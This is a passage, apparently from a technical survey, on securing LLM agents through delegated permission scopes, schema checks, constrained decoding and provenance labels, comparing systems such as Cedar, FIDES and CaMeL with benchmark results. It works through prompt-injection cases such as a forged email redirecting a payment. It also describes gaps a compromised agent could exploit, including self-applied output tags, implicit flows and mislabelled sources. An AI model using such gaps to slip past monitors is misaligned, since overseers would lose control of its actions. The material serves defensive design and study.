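Context-free grammars can describe nested structures, such as database queries that contain other queries, but no algorithm can decide inclusion for every pair of these grammars. For any program and input, one can construct a grammar that generates every string except complete records of a run in which the program halts on that input. If the parent's scope is this grammar and the child's scope allows any string, the child's scope fits inside the parent's exactly when the program never halts. An algorithm for inclusion would therefore solve the halting problem, which is undecidable.

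| Language for scopes | Is this call in scope? | Is the child's scope inside the parent's? |
|---|---|---|
| Finite list | One lookup | One lookup per item |
| Single prefix | One string comparison | One string comparison |
| Regular expression | Polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| Context-free grammar | Polynomial time | Undecidable |

Checking a single call against a scope, the middle column, is manageable in every row. The monitor can therefore check each call against the child's scope and those of all its ancestors, instead of comparing scopes at the handover, much as a service checks every condition on a macaroon. No call can then exceed the root's scope, even if nobody can tell whether one grammar includes another. However, each call takes longer to check in a long chain, and an overly broad delegation is discovered only when an agent tries to use the extra permissions.

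### A language designed for comparison

The other solution is to restrict what the policy language can express. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) presents an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services that can express more than lists but still lets a program compare any two valid policies. A Cedar policy permits or forbids a user or group to take an action on a resource, possibly under conditions. A request succeeds if at least one "permit" policy applies to it and no "forbid" policy does.

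To compare two sets of policies, Cedar's symbolic compiler translates both into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. For permission narrowing, the formula would be

there is a request ρ such that the child's policies permit ρ and the parent's do not.

Any such request the solver finds is a concrete example of excess permission. If the solver proves that none exists, the child's permissions stay within the parent's for every possible request. Testing, as *AutoCedar* (2026) notes, compares policies only on a finite set of examples. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), the solver looks for a request together with a store of users, groups and resources, so the result doesn't depend on who is currently in which group.

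Cutler and colleagues give the example of an app for shared to-do lists. One policy lets every user create lists and see the lists they own, and another forbids interns to create lists. A developer tries to merge the two into one. The solver finds that an intern who could see his own lists no longer can, because the merged policy excludes interns from both creating and seeing lists. The merged policy is therefore not equivalent to the original two, but it would still pass a test for permission narrowing, since it only takes permissions away.

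Cutler and colleagues limited what Cedar can express to guarantee that the solver could always reach a correct answer. Cedar has no general loops, and its translation uses only decidable kinds of logic. Some facts, such as that no group can indirectly contain itself, would normally require a statement about all groups. The compiler replaces these with a finite list of statements about particular groups. In their example applications, translating and solving a question took 75.1 milliseconds on average, which is slow for a check on every call but acceptable for one on every handover.

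According to *How We Built Cedar*, Cedar's evaluator ignores a policy that produces an error. If a "forbid" policy is ignored, a request that it should have stopped may succeed. Cedar's validator catches most such errors before anyone uses the policy.

### Permissions that can change

Comparing two policies shows what each permits as written, but not what users could eventually gain if some of their actions change permissions. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied this question in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), using a table of users, files and rights like the one in Anderson's reference monitor. A fixed set of commands can change the table. For example, one command might give Ben the right to read a file if Ana owns it. Others create or remove users and files. A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell that did not contain it before.

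Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether a right can leak. A system of this kind can imitate any computer program. Each user stands for one square of the program's memory, the user's rights in the table record what the square contains, and each command carries out one step. Creating a user adds a square, so the memory has no limit. One right appears only when the program halts, and no algorithm can predict for every program whether it will halt.

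The question becomes decidable if each command makes only one elementary change to the table, or if no command creates users or files. In the second case, the table has finitely many possible contents, so a program can search them all. Lipton and Snyder (1977) found a linear-time algorithm for the take-grant model, in which rights spread only along explicit "take" and "grant" links.

Permission narrowing is an especially convenient restriction of this sort. A chain can grow without limit, but each new agent starts with a subset of an existing agent's permissions. By the induction above, a right can appear in the chain only if the root had it.

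This reasoning fails if a permitted call can change permissions. An agent might be able to share a folder, add a user to a group or approve a request for a broader token. In the to-do app, an owner who shares a list with the interns' team gives every intern the right to read it, although no policy has changed. Once such calls are in the manifest, the subset test on tokens no longer determines who can end up with access, and the question of Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman applies again. A designer can avoid this problem by keeping calls that change permissions out of agents' manifests.

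### What the model checking covers

Patil checked the design with TLA+, a language for describing a system as a set of states and the steps between them. The description covers how the service issues tokens, narrows scopes, enforces manifests, links hashes and revokes tokens. A program called TLC visited every reachable state in two configurations, one with 368,509 states and the other with 2,744,789. It tested all six deterministic properties in each state and found no violations.

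An exhaustive search of this kind can find rare sequences of events that ordinary tests miss, but it cannot find a fault that requires more agents or permissions than the chosen configuration contains. This limit hardly matters for permission narrowing, because the induction already covers chains of any length. It matters more for properties with no equally simple proof, such as revocation.

The search also didn't cover the Python program that the agents use, because TLC examined only a TLA+ description of the service. TLC would still find no violations if the Python code compared scopes incorrectly or treated two spellings of one address as different addresses. Patil tested the code on 29 awkward cases, including unusual encodings, revoked tokens and a chain of 32 handovers. The code passed them all, but it could still have a bug in an untested case.

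Cedar has a similar gap, although its developers did more to narrow it. Cutler and colleagues used the proof assistant Lean to prove properties of a model of the language, and the proofs hold for configurations of any size. The working version is a separate program written in Rust. The developers run the model and the program on many random inputs and look for differences, which makes a mismatch less likely but doesn't rule it out.

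### Correctly enforced and still too broad

The induction shows that no agent exceeds the root's scope, so if that scope is too broad, every agent down the chain can have more access than it needs. This can easily happen in Patil's design, because the root's scope comes from the user's role. A caseworker's role may cover the records of thousands of citizens when the task concerns only one.

Deriving the root grant from the user's request makes it narrower, but the derivation can go wrong. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, studied systems in which a model reads the request and writes the permissions. In long conversations, the agent software replaces earlier messages with a model-written summary, and the permissions may then come from the summary. In one test, the user had stated whom to pay, and an attacker had planted a different account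 in a document. Permissions based on the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases, while those based on the user's own words never allowed it. The monitor enforced each grant correctly, including those that allowed payment to the attacker.

Patil warns that a wildcard manifest entry such as `/api/records/*`, which covers every call under that address, may allow more than anyone intended. The permission can also grow over time. If a developer later adds a call under that address that exports all records, every agent with the wildcard can use it immediately, without a new token or subset test. A manifest that lists each call separately instead blocks new calls until someone updates it.

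Scopes can also be too coarse to separate good uses of a call from bad ones. Muruaga's proofs apply to types of action, so if emails to colleagues and emails to strangers both count as "send email", an agent allowed to email colleagues may also email strangers. Splitting the type in two fixes this case, but no list of types captures the purpose of a call. The records agent that uses permitted queries for demographic profiling stays within its scope. In Muruaga's tests of a fully compromised model, 38.6% of attempts at destruction and 90.5% of attempts at manipulation succeeded until the monitor also had a written specification of the task.

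A rule about sequences can catch harmful combinations of permitted calls, but delegation can also pass information to an agent that could not have fetched it itself. Tallam describes two agents that each read a different dataset and a third that combines their results. The third agent's token may not permit access to either dataset, and the combination may reveal something that neither contains on its own. This can happen even when every token in the chain is narrower than its parent, because tokens restrict only the calls that agents make, and the data reaches the third agent in ordinary messages.

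## Checking that outputs match a schema

A schema, a written description of the form an output must take, can restrict the messages that agents send one another. Suppose that in the disability-benefit example, a decision agent passes an eligibility result to an agent that arranges payments. The agents exchange JSON, a text format that stores values under named fields. JSON Schema, the usual language for describing JSON documents, can define the result like this:

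```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "decision": {"enum": ["eligible", "ineligible", "needs_review"]},
    "monthly_amount": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 2000},
    "reason_code": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 16}
  },
  "required": ["decision", "monthly_amount", "reason_code"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The result must have exactly three fields. The decision is one of three values, the amount is a whole number up to 2,000, and the reason code refers to one of 16 standard reasons in a fixed list.

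### Validation and constrained decoding

A validator checks a finished output against a schema. Suppose the agent writes `{"decision": "probably eligible", "monthly_amount": "640"}`. The validator finds three faults: the decision is not a permitted value, the amount is text instead of a number because it is in quotation marks, and the reason code is missing. The receiving software can then reject the output or request a new one.

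JSON Schema accepts anything the schema does not rule out. Viotti (2025) notes in *Blaze* that the keyword "minimum" applies only to numbers, so without `"type": "integer"`, the string "plenty" would pass as an amount. Without the last line of the schema, an agent could add its own field and fill it with free text.

Constrained decoding enforces the schema while the model is still writing. It repeats four steps for each token:

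1. The engine works out which tokens could come next in a valid document, given the text so far.
2. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary.
3. The engine sets the score of every invalid token to minus infinity, which gives it a probability of zero.
4. The software picks one of the remaining tokens and adds it to the text.

When the model reaches the decision field, the engine allows only tokens that begin one of the three permitted values, so the model cannot write "probably". The engine blocks the quotation mark at the start of the amount, which forces the model to write a number instead of a string. After the model writes 640, the engine blocks all digits because a fourth digit would take the amount above 2,000. The engine allows the closing brace only after the model has written the reason code.

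This method requires control over the software that runs the model. An agency that receives results from a contractor's agent cannot tell how that agent produced them, so it has to validate them. A constrained output can also be invalid if the model reaches a length limit before finishing the document.

Constrained decoding can hide uncertainty that validation could have exposed. If a model outputs "probably eligible" in a field that permits only "eligible" or "ineligible", validation fails and someone might review the case. With constrained decoding, the model can output only a permitted value, so the uncertainty is lost unless the schema includes an option such as "needs_review".

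### The cost of validation

Validating output against a small schema like this one takes little compute, but dynamic references can make some schemas very hard to check. JSON Schema lets schemas reuse parts of themselves through references, and its 2020-12 version added dynamic references, whose target depends on the path the validator took to reach them. *Validation of Modern JSON Schema* (2023) proves that validation is PSPACE-complete with dynamic references, but takes polynomial time if their number is bounded by a constant. In its experiments, validation became impractical for a schema of fewer than 250 lines.

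In practice, schema authors can avoid dynamic references. Viotti found only 10 of them in more than 31,000 schemas from GitHub. *Blaze* speeds up ordinary validation by translating a schema into a list of simple instructions in advance. The translation takes seconds to minutes, and checking a document then takes, on average, about a tenth of the time that existing validators need. Viotti also found that several popular validators sometimes return wrong results, so a schema check is exact only if the validator implements the schema language correctly.

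### Coverage and speed of constrained decoding

Engines for constrained decoding often support only part of JSON Schema. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) collected 9,558 schemas from real software and tested six engines on most of them. It recorded how many schemas each engine accepted and how many of those led to valid output. The table shows two of its collections, one of function calls and one of schemas with 100 to 500 fields.

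| Engine | Function calls: accepted | Of those, valid | Large schemas: accepted | Of those, valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model alone) | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 98% | 60% | 69% |
| Llamacpp | 98% | 97% | 61% | 63% |
| Outlines | 99% | 96% | 47% | 6% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 100% | 9% | 100% |

The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's engine ran with OpenAI's own model and the others ran with a small open one. Outlines did badly largely because it exceeded a 40-second time limit. OpenAI's engine rejected most of the large schemas but produced valid output for every one it accepted. For security, rejecting a schema is better than accepting it and then failing to enforce it. On the official JSON Schema test suite, XGrammar let some invalid output through in 38 of the 45 categories, and Guidance did so in one.

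These results date from early 2025, and later tests on simpler schemas produced better results. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, ran five small models on 14 tasks. Without constrained decoding, four of the models produced valid output on 79% to 93% of tasks, and the fifth did so on all of them. With either Outlines or XGrammar, all five reached 100%.

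The time needed to prepare a schema depends on the engine. In Chavan's tests, XGrammar took 4 to 8 milliseconds, while Outlines took 2.0 to 4.9 seconds on average. Constrained decoding can also save time. Geng and colleagues found that Guidance cut the time per token on function calls from 15.4 to 6.4 milliseconds, because it fills in text that the schema fixes, such as field names, without running the model for each token.

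Agents make the engine's work harder because a single request may offer hundreds of tools, each with its own schema. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an engine that reuses parts shared by several schemas and switches to a tool's schema when the model writes the tool's name. The paper reports that this engine compiles schemas more than six times faster than earlier ones and adds almost no delay overall.

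Outputs may still fail to match a schema when the model's provider enforces it. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested three commercial models both with the schema only in the prompt and with the provider also enforcing it. With enforcement, the share of outputs that passed the JSON check rose from 86% to 96% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but fell from 87% to 81% for GPT-5.4. The finished output is therefore worth validating even when the provider promises to enforce the schema.

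### What a conforming output can still get wrong

If the validator is correct, an output that passes has the declared fields, each value has the declared type, and numbers and lists stay within their declared limits. A schema can also link fields, for instance by requiring an amount of zero whenever the decision is "ineligible". These checks examine only the output itself, so they cannot establish whether its values are true, fair or harmless, which depends on outside facts.

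The result `{"decision": "ineligible", "monthly_amount": 0, "reason_code": 7}` passes the schema check if the citizen really is ineligible, but also if the model misread a medical report, or rejected the claim because of the citizen's ethnicity and then picked an acceptable reason code. Patil acknowledges the same gap in SentinelAgent's output check, where an eligibility result based on biased reasoning passes because its type is permitted.

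False values are common. All 21 models in *The Structured Output Benchmark* passed the JSON check more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. When the provider enforced the schema, the accuracy of the values changed by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points.

Constrained decoding helps when a model produces the right answer in the wrong format. In Chavan's tests, two models wrote the prices on a receipt as text, but with constrained decoding they wrote every price as a correct number. Constrained decoding could not fix errors in how a model interpreted the task. When the task called for a web search and an email, the smallest model requested only the search, which still matched the schema because the schema required at least one call. Another model requested both, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

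Constraints can also introduce errors. Geng and colleagues give a made-up example in which a model would otherwise write 89,000, but the engine blocks the comma and the model writes 890000, which is ten times too large. In the eligibility result, the engine would allow the comma, because JSON also uses commas to separate fields. A model generating 1,200 could write the 1 and the comma, and would then have to continue with the next field. The result would match the schema but award the citizen 1 a month instead of 1,200.

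Other exact checks can catch some false values by consulting trusted records. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) mentions an airline agent that can cancel a flight that has already flown. The request may be well formed, but a program that looks up the flight can block it. If a formula sets the benefit, a program can also recompute the amount from the citizen's file. These lookups can't determine whether a medical report supports a finding of disability.

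### How much a narrow field can carry

Schemas provide security when an attacker controls the model that writes the output. Suppose a citizen uploads a letter with hidden instructions, and the decision agent follows them. The attacker can choose any output that the schema allows, but no others.

A field with n allowed values can carry at most log₂ n bits. The reason code has 16 values, so it carries at most 4 bits. The whole eligibility result can take 3 × 2,001 × 16 = 96,048 values, so it carries less than 17 bits. A free-text field of 200 printable ASCII characters, with 95 options for each, can carry about 1,314 bits, which is enough for an instruction to the payment agent.

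The bound applies to the values, not to the raw text of the document. Field order and spacing can carry extra information without affecting validity. The receiving software can remove this channel by extracting the three values and writing a new document from them.

Repeated calls add up. If the attacker controls k outputs with n allowed values each, there are nᵏ possible sequences, which carry at most

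log₂(nᵏ) = k × log₂ n bits.

A reason code with 16 possible values carries up to 4 bits, so ten codes carry up to 40 bits, the equivalent of five characters of ordinary text, and a thousand carry up to 4,000 bits, or 500 characters. If the attacker can also make a call fail, failure counts as a seventeenth value and the limit rises to about 4.1 bits per call. A monitor can keep the total within a budget by counting calls, as it does payments.

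Even a few bits can do great harm. The choice between "eligible" and "ineligible" takes one bit, and it decides whether the citizen gets any money. The bound limits only how many outcomes an attacker can choose between, so the designer has to make sure each one is tolerable.

The meaning of the values matters as well as their number. Forty bits of reason codes are not an instruction unless a downstream component decodes them as text. A choice among a thousand fixed sentences carries only about 10 bits, but it would be dangerous if one of the sentences were "Pay the full amount at once".

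### Passing typed values to the model that acts

Several designs use narrow types to separate a model that reads untrusted text from a model that acts. They build on Simon Willison's 2023 "Dual LLM" pattern, in which a quarantined model reads the text and a privileged model chooses the actions. The privileged model can refer to the quarantined model's answers by name but never receives their content. For example, it can forward a summary of an email to the user, but it cannot choose an action based on what the email says.

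Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, allow such decisions by letting through four types of value: integers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. They tried this on three agents, each with a quarantined model. The shopping agent's model turns each product review into two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for its relevance. The calendar agent's model reduces an email to a list of standard time slots, and the bug-fixing agent's model reduces a bug report to a category, file numbers and line numbers.

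| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attacks succeeding, undefended | Attacks succeeding, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The drawbacks of requiring a schema depend on how much of the task fits into narrow types. A meeting time fits completely, but a bug report often explains in ordinary language what went wrong. Without that explanation, the bug-fixing agent succeeded about a third less often. Jacob and colleagues also needed considerable testing to find a workable schema for this task.

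Output that matches the schema can still contain false information. A dishonest reviewer can produce a score of 10, and a misleading bug report can send the agent to the wrong file. The shopping agent limits the damage by using the median score. One hostile review among many barely moves the median if the others broadly agree, but a seller who posts dozens of fake reviews can still shift it.

Jacob and colleagues argue that a number cannot contain a command. Relying on this is safest when the number's size is limited, because an integer of unlimited length can encode text of any length. They cap the length of lists for a related reason, and it makes sense to give every number a range too.

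*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, a system that includes each value's type in its provenance label. Its planner, the model that chooses actions, can ask an isolated model a question about untrusted text and specify a schema for the answer. FIDES ranks types by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no values to choices from a fixed list to free text. A policy can let an untrusted yes-or-no answer influence a payment, because the answer carries at most one bit from the text, but forbid untrusted free text from doing so. The guarantees do not cover side channels such as timing.

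The list of choices must not come from the attacker. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which models agents in a small formal programming language, gives the same limit of log₂ n bits each time a program treats an untrusted value as trusted, but only if the designer fixes the n values in advance. If a program built the list from the headings of an untrusted document, the attacker could write an instruction as a heading and then select it. In the paper's case study, the program can treat yes-or-no values and category labels as trusted, but not account numbers or email subject lines.

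The same approach works between agents. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a paper on guardrails for groups of agents, tests FIDES as a baseline, treating messages from other agents as untrusted. The planner receives only references to those messages, plus yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list when it needs them to choose its next step.

### The output check in SentinelAgent

SentinelAgent's output check is much coarser than a JSON schema check. Each permission has a set of permitted type tags, which are names for kinds of output. After every call, the service compares the tags on the agent's output with this set. In Patil's walkthrough, the records agent makes a permitted query but returns an output tagged `demographic_profile`. The service blocks the output because the permitted tags are `record_data`, `summary` and `count`. The output check therefore appears to catch misuse that the check on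 calls had to allow.

Whether it does so depends on who attaches the tag, which Patil does not specify. According to the preprint, agents in a real deployment would return typed objects, and tags stand in for them in simulation. If the agent tags its own output, a compromised agent can tag the profile as a `summary` and get it through. If a trusted program attaches the tag, it has to work out what the output is. It can recognise a count by its form, but it may not be able to tell a demographic profile from an innocent summary, since both may be a few paragraphs of text. In either case, the tag may be wrong even though the lookup in the permitted set is exact.

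Patil also describes the check in two incompatible ways. The formal definition and the walkthrough use an allow-list, which blocks any tag that is not on it. The step-by-step protocol blocks an output only if one of its tags is on a list of prohibited tags. The table compares the two, assuming the prohibited list contains only `demographic_profile`.

| Output | Allow-list | Prohibited list |
|---|---|---|
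| A number tagged `count` | Allow | Allow |
| A profile tagged `demographic_profile` | Block | Block |
| A profile tagged `applicant_segments` | Block | Allow |
| A profile tagged `summary` | Allow | Allow |
| A profile with no tag | Allow | Allow |

Only the allow-list stops an attacker from evading the check by inventing a new tag, which is the advantage Patil claims for the design. Neither version stops a false tag. The last row follows from the formal definition, which requires every tag on the output to be in the permitted set. An output with no tags meets this condition, so the rule should also require at least one tag.

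A stricter design would test the outputs themselves. A program can confirm that a count is a whole number within a plausible range, and it can compare returned record data field by field with what the database sent. No such test can distinguish an ordinary summary of a citizen's records from a demographic profile. Making that distinction requires judging what the text is about, and that judgment has an error rate, even though Patil classifies output schema conformance as deterministic.

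## Tracking where data came from

A payment request can match its schema and still send money to a thief, because the account number came from the thief's email. To catch this, a monitor needs a record of where the account number came from. Information-flow control keeps this record in provenance labels. The system labels data as it arrives, computes a label for everything derived from it, and checks the labels when the agent calls a tool.

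### How labels combine

A label usually has two parts. Integrity records whether the data came from a trusted source, and confidentiality records who may receive it. In the simplest scheme, data is either trusted or untrusted, and either public or secret.

The labels have an order, written ⊑, where a ⊑ b means that data labelled a may flow to a place meant for data labelled b. Trusted data may go where untrusted data may go, and public data may go where secret data may go, but not the reverse. When a program combines data labelled a and b, the result gets their join, a ⊔ b, which is the lowest label at or above both. One untrusted input therefore makes the result untrusted, and one secret input makes it secret:

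(untrusted, public) ⊔ (trusted, secret) = (untrusted, secret).

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, the FIDES paper, also describes labels that list the possible writers and permitted readers of data. The join of two labels takes the union of the writers and the intersection of the readers. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

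In ordinary code, a program can trace which inputs a result depends on. Nobody can do this reliably for a language model, so the safe rule is to label the model's output with the join of the labels of everything in its context. After the model reads one untrusted email, everything it writes counts as untrusted. Some researchers try to find the messages that influenced a response and regenerate it from those alone, which can justify a less restrictive label.

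At the tool call, the FIDES paper proposes two basic rules:

- The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the choice of tool and all the arguments are trusted.
- The agent may send data through a channel only if everyone who receives it there is a permitted reader.

Both rules are exact checks, because a program only has to compare labels.

### A payment address from an email

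Suppose a user writes, "Pay my plumber the $240 I owe her. Her payment address is in her last email."

| Step | Value | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | $240 | Trusted |
| The agent fetches the email | The email's text | Untrusted |
| A model extracts the address from the text | The payment address | Untrusted |
| The agent proposes the payment | $240 and the address together | Trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted |

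The monitor blocks the payment whatever the email contains, so a thief who forges an email from the plumber cannot redirect the money by finding better wording. But it also blocks the payment the user asked for when the email is genuine, because the label shows only that the address came from an email, not whether it is the plumber's. If the agent can take the address from a list of saved payees that only the user can edit, every argument is trusted and the payment goes through.

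### Noninterference

Noninterference requires that what an observer sees does not depend on the secrets. Let Obs(p, s) be everything the observer sees when the agent runs with public inputs p and secrets s. Then noninterference means that

Obs(p, s₁) = Obs(p, s₂) for all p, s₁ and s₂.

There is a matching definition for integrity, under which changing the untrusted inputs must not change the trusted actions, such as payments.

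The equation compares two runs. Suppose an agent reads the user's salary and then writes to a recruiter, "I'd like to hear more." The message reveals nothing about the salary if the agent would have written the same thing whatever the salary was, but it reveals something if the agent would have written "I accept" for a lower salary. The monitor observes the same run in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them.

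The monitor therefore has to enforce a stricter rule about single runs. According to *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, this rule would essentially forbid an agent from making any call with publicly visible effects after a call that may read secrets. The two-state automaton for confidential records worked this way, and it would block the message to the recruiter even in the harmless case.

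FIDES provides a weaker guarantee called explicit secrecy. Replaying the exact sequence of steps the agent performed on data with different secrets must produce the same public results. This rules out copying a secret into a public place, but it doesn't cover what an observer could learn from which steps the agent chose.

### CaMeL plans before it reads

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, builds on Willison's split between a privileged and a quarantined model. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL with temporal logic, describes the original design:

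1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. It has not seen any untrusted text.
2. An interpreter runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs something from untrusted text, the quarantined model reads the text and returns a value. It has no tools.
4. The interpreter stores the value with two tags, one for where it came from ("Sources") and one for who may read it ("Readers").
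5. Before each tool call, a policy receives the tool, the arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny".

For the plumber, the plan would fetch the latest email, use the quarantined model to extract the address, and send $240 to that address. The email can't add a call to the plan, because the plan was complete before the quarantined model read the email. The email can still determine the address, so CaMeL needs the tags as well as the split between models. The policy denies the payment because the address is tagged as coming from an email.

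Because the planner writes the whole program in advance, it must know the form of each tool's output before seeing any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, found that the default tool descriptions in two benchmarks omitted this information. Agents without CaMeL can work out an output's structure by looking at it, but CaMeL's planner performed poorly until the researchers added full descriptions. They consider writing these a modest, one-time job for each set of tools.

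The choice of Python also makes CaMeL harder to verify. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that dynamic types, exceptions and code that inspects itself make it difficult to establish in advance where information can flow. CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is sound, and *The LLMbda Calculus* identifies flows that it misses.

### FIDES decides one step at a time

FIDES keeps the usual agent loop, in which the planner sees the result of one call before choosing the next, but it controls what the planner sees:

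1. The planner reads the user's request and proposes a tool call.
2. When the tool returns data, FIDES compares the label of each field with the label of the planner's context. It replaces any field that would raise the context's label with a variable name, and shows the planner the rest.
3. The planner can use a variable name as an argument in a later call. FIDES inserts the hidden value, with its label, just before the call.
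4. If the planner needs a summary or a detail from hidden text, it asks an isolated model without tools. FIDES puts the answer in a new variable, labelled with the join of everything that went into it.
5. The planner can also open a variable and read it. The context then takes on the variable's label, and so does every call that the planner proposes from then on.
6. Before each call, a policy checks the label of the call itself and the label of each argument.

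The separate labels in step 6 allow useful exceptions. If a user asks the agent to send three emails to a colleague, the planner can choose the messaging tool and the recipient without reading the emails. A policy can require both choices to be trusted while accepting an untrusted message body. For the plumber's payment, the same policy engine would require a trusted address, and FIDES would block the payment as CaMeL does.

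### Task success and token cost

Most published results come from AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings and 36 tasks that an attacker tries to make the agent perform. Narisetty and colleagues cite CaMeL's reported results with OpenAI's o3. CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

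*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* tested FIDES with GPT-4o and compared it with a basic agent that shows all tool results to its planner. The table gives the share of tasks completed without an attack. The last column shows how many tasks require the agent to see untrusted or secret data before it can choose its next tool call or its answer.

| Setting | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks | Tasks that depend on data |
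|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Across the settings, the basic agent's average score fell from 84% to 42% with the checks on, while FIDES averaged 50%. Hiding data from the planner thus recovered only part of the loss. Some failures came from GPT-4o, which often confused variable names or failed to use the isolated model. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES scored an average of 16 points higher than the basic agent with checks, and its score on travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%.

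After the researchers removed misjudged cases, 152 attacks had succeeded against the basic agent without checks, 21 against FIDES without checks, and none against either with checks. Labelling was easier in the test than it would be in practice, because the researchers marked as untrusted every field that any of the benchmark's attacks used, and a company that deploys FIDES has no list of the fields attackers will use.

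How much CaMeL reduces task completion also depends on the policy and the setting. On the banking tasks, *The LLMbda Calculus* found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of tasks it completed. The paper's own agent, with its checks always on, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without checks, and resisted the attack in all but 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) achieved results comparable to CaMeL's on all four AgentDojo settings. Its agent runs in a single ordinary loop and uses a type system to track information, instead of separate planning and reading models.

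Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to handle because almost everything on the screen may be untrusted. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) measured token use on 17 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work. One version added a redundancy check to tell real page elements from spoofed ones. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) compared its own agent, SA-CUA, with an undefended agent and a version of CaMeL, all running on GPT-5.6-Luna.

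| System | Source | Tokens relative to an undefended agent |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, AgentDojo | Narisetty and colleagues | 2.8× input, 2.7× output |
| CaMeL, OSWorld | *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* | 1.6× input, 35× output |
| CaMeL with redundancy check, OSWorld | *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* | 4.7× input, 46× output |
| SA-CUA, per successful run | *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* | 7.5× planner tokens, without caching |
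| CaMeL version, per successful run | *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* | About 0.2× |

The rows are not directly comparable. The defended agents on OSWorld had up to five attempts at each task, which probably accounts for some of the increase. The agent in the last row succeeded on only a few tasks, so its low figure is due more to failure than to efficiency. The FIDES paper gives no token figures but says that each question to the isolated model adds a turn.

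These results don't show how the systems would fare against an attacker who studies them first. Narisetty and colleagues point out that AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, and that twelve earlier defences looked strong against fixed attacks until researchers designed new attacks to defeat them. Those defences tried to recognise malicious text. A label check doesn't, so an attacker has no classifier to fool, but could still look for flows that the labels miss.

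### What labels miss

In an implicit flow, information reaches a value through a decision, without being copied. In the textbook example, a program runs "if secret = 1 then x := 1, else x := 0". Afterwards x equals the secret, although the program only assigned constants to it. A system that tracks only copying would leave x labeled public. Giving x the condition's label as well fixes this, but it spreads restrictive labels further and blocks more harmless actions. FIDES deliberately leaves implicit flows out of its guarantee. CaMeL has a strict mode that also labels values according to the conditions that control them.

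*The LLMbda Calculus* proves that a system can track every flow in a complete programming language for agents, including agents that write and run their own code. Because language models choose words at random, its version of noninterference compares the probabilities of what an observer sees, but ignores what the observer could learn from whether a run finishes. The proof assistant Lean checked the proof, and the theorems describe the same program that runs the agents.

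Even perfect tracking depends on correct labels at the source. Most systems label whatever the user types as trusted, so a stranger's text is mislabeled if someone tricks the user into pasting it. Narisetty and colleagues add that in the deployed form of FIDES, data counts as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. Confidentiality labels can be wrong too. FIDES infers an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, who may have shared it more widely.

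Designers usually leave text shown to the user unchecked because they treat it as harmless. An email can contain instructions that make the isolated model return an empty or misleading summary, and FIDES will pass that summary on. In the one attack that AgentDojo counted as successful against the agent in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, the agent booked the hotel the user wanted but quoted reviews in which the attacker recommended another. The policy allowed this because the user was allowed to read public reviews. AgentDojo was arguably too strict here, but a user who trusted such a quotation could choose what the attacker recommended.

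Some tasks require untrusted content to determine the agent's next action. For example, the request "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" doesn't specify which tools the agent will need. Several of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks most of them as intended. Finer labels can allow the agent to complete some tasks of this kind. FIDES failed to return a password-reset link because it labelled all email text alike, but a system that authenticated senders could accept links from the right company.

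Trusted data can also lead to a bad decision. In another banking task, the user wanted the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. GPT-4o could see the amounts and dates but not the descriptions, which FIDES had hidden because they were untrusted. The model decided that a large payment looked suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. Every input to the decision was trusted, so the policy allowed the change.

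### Endorsement

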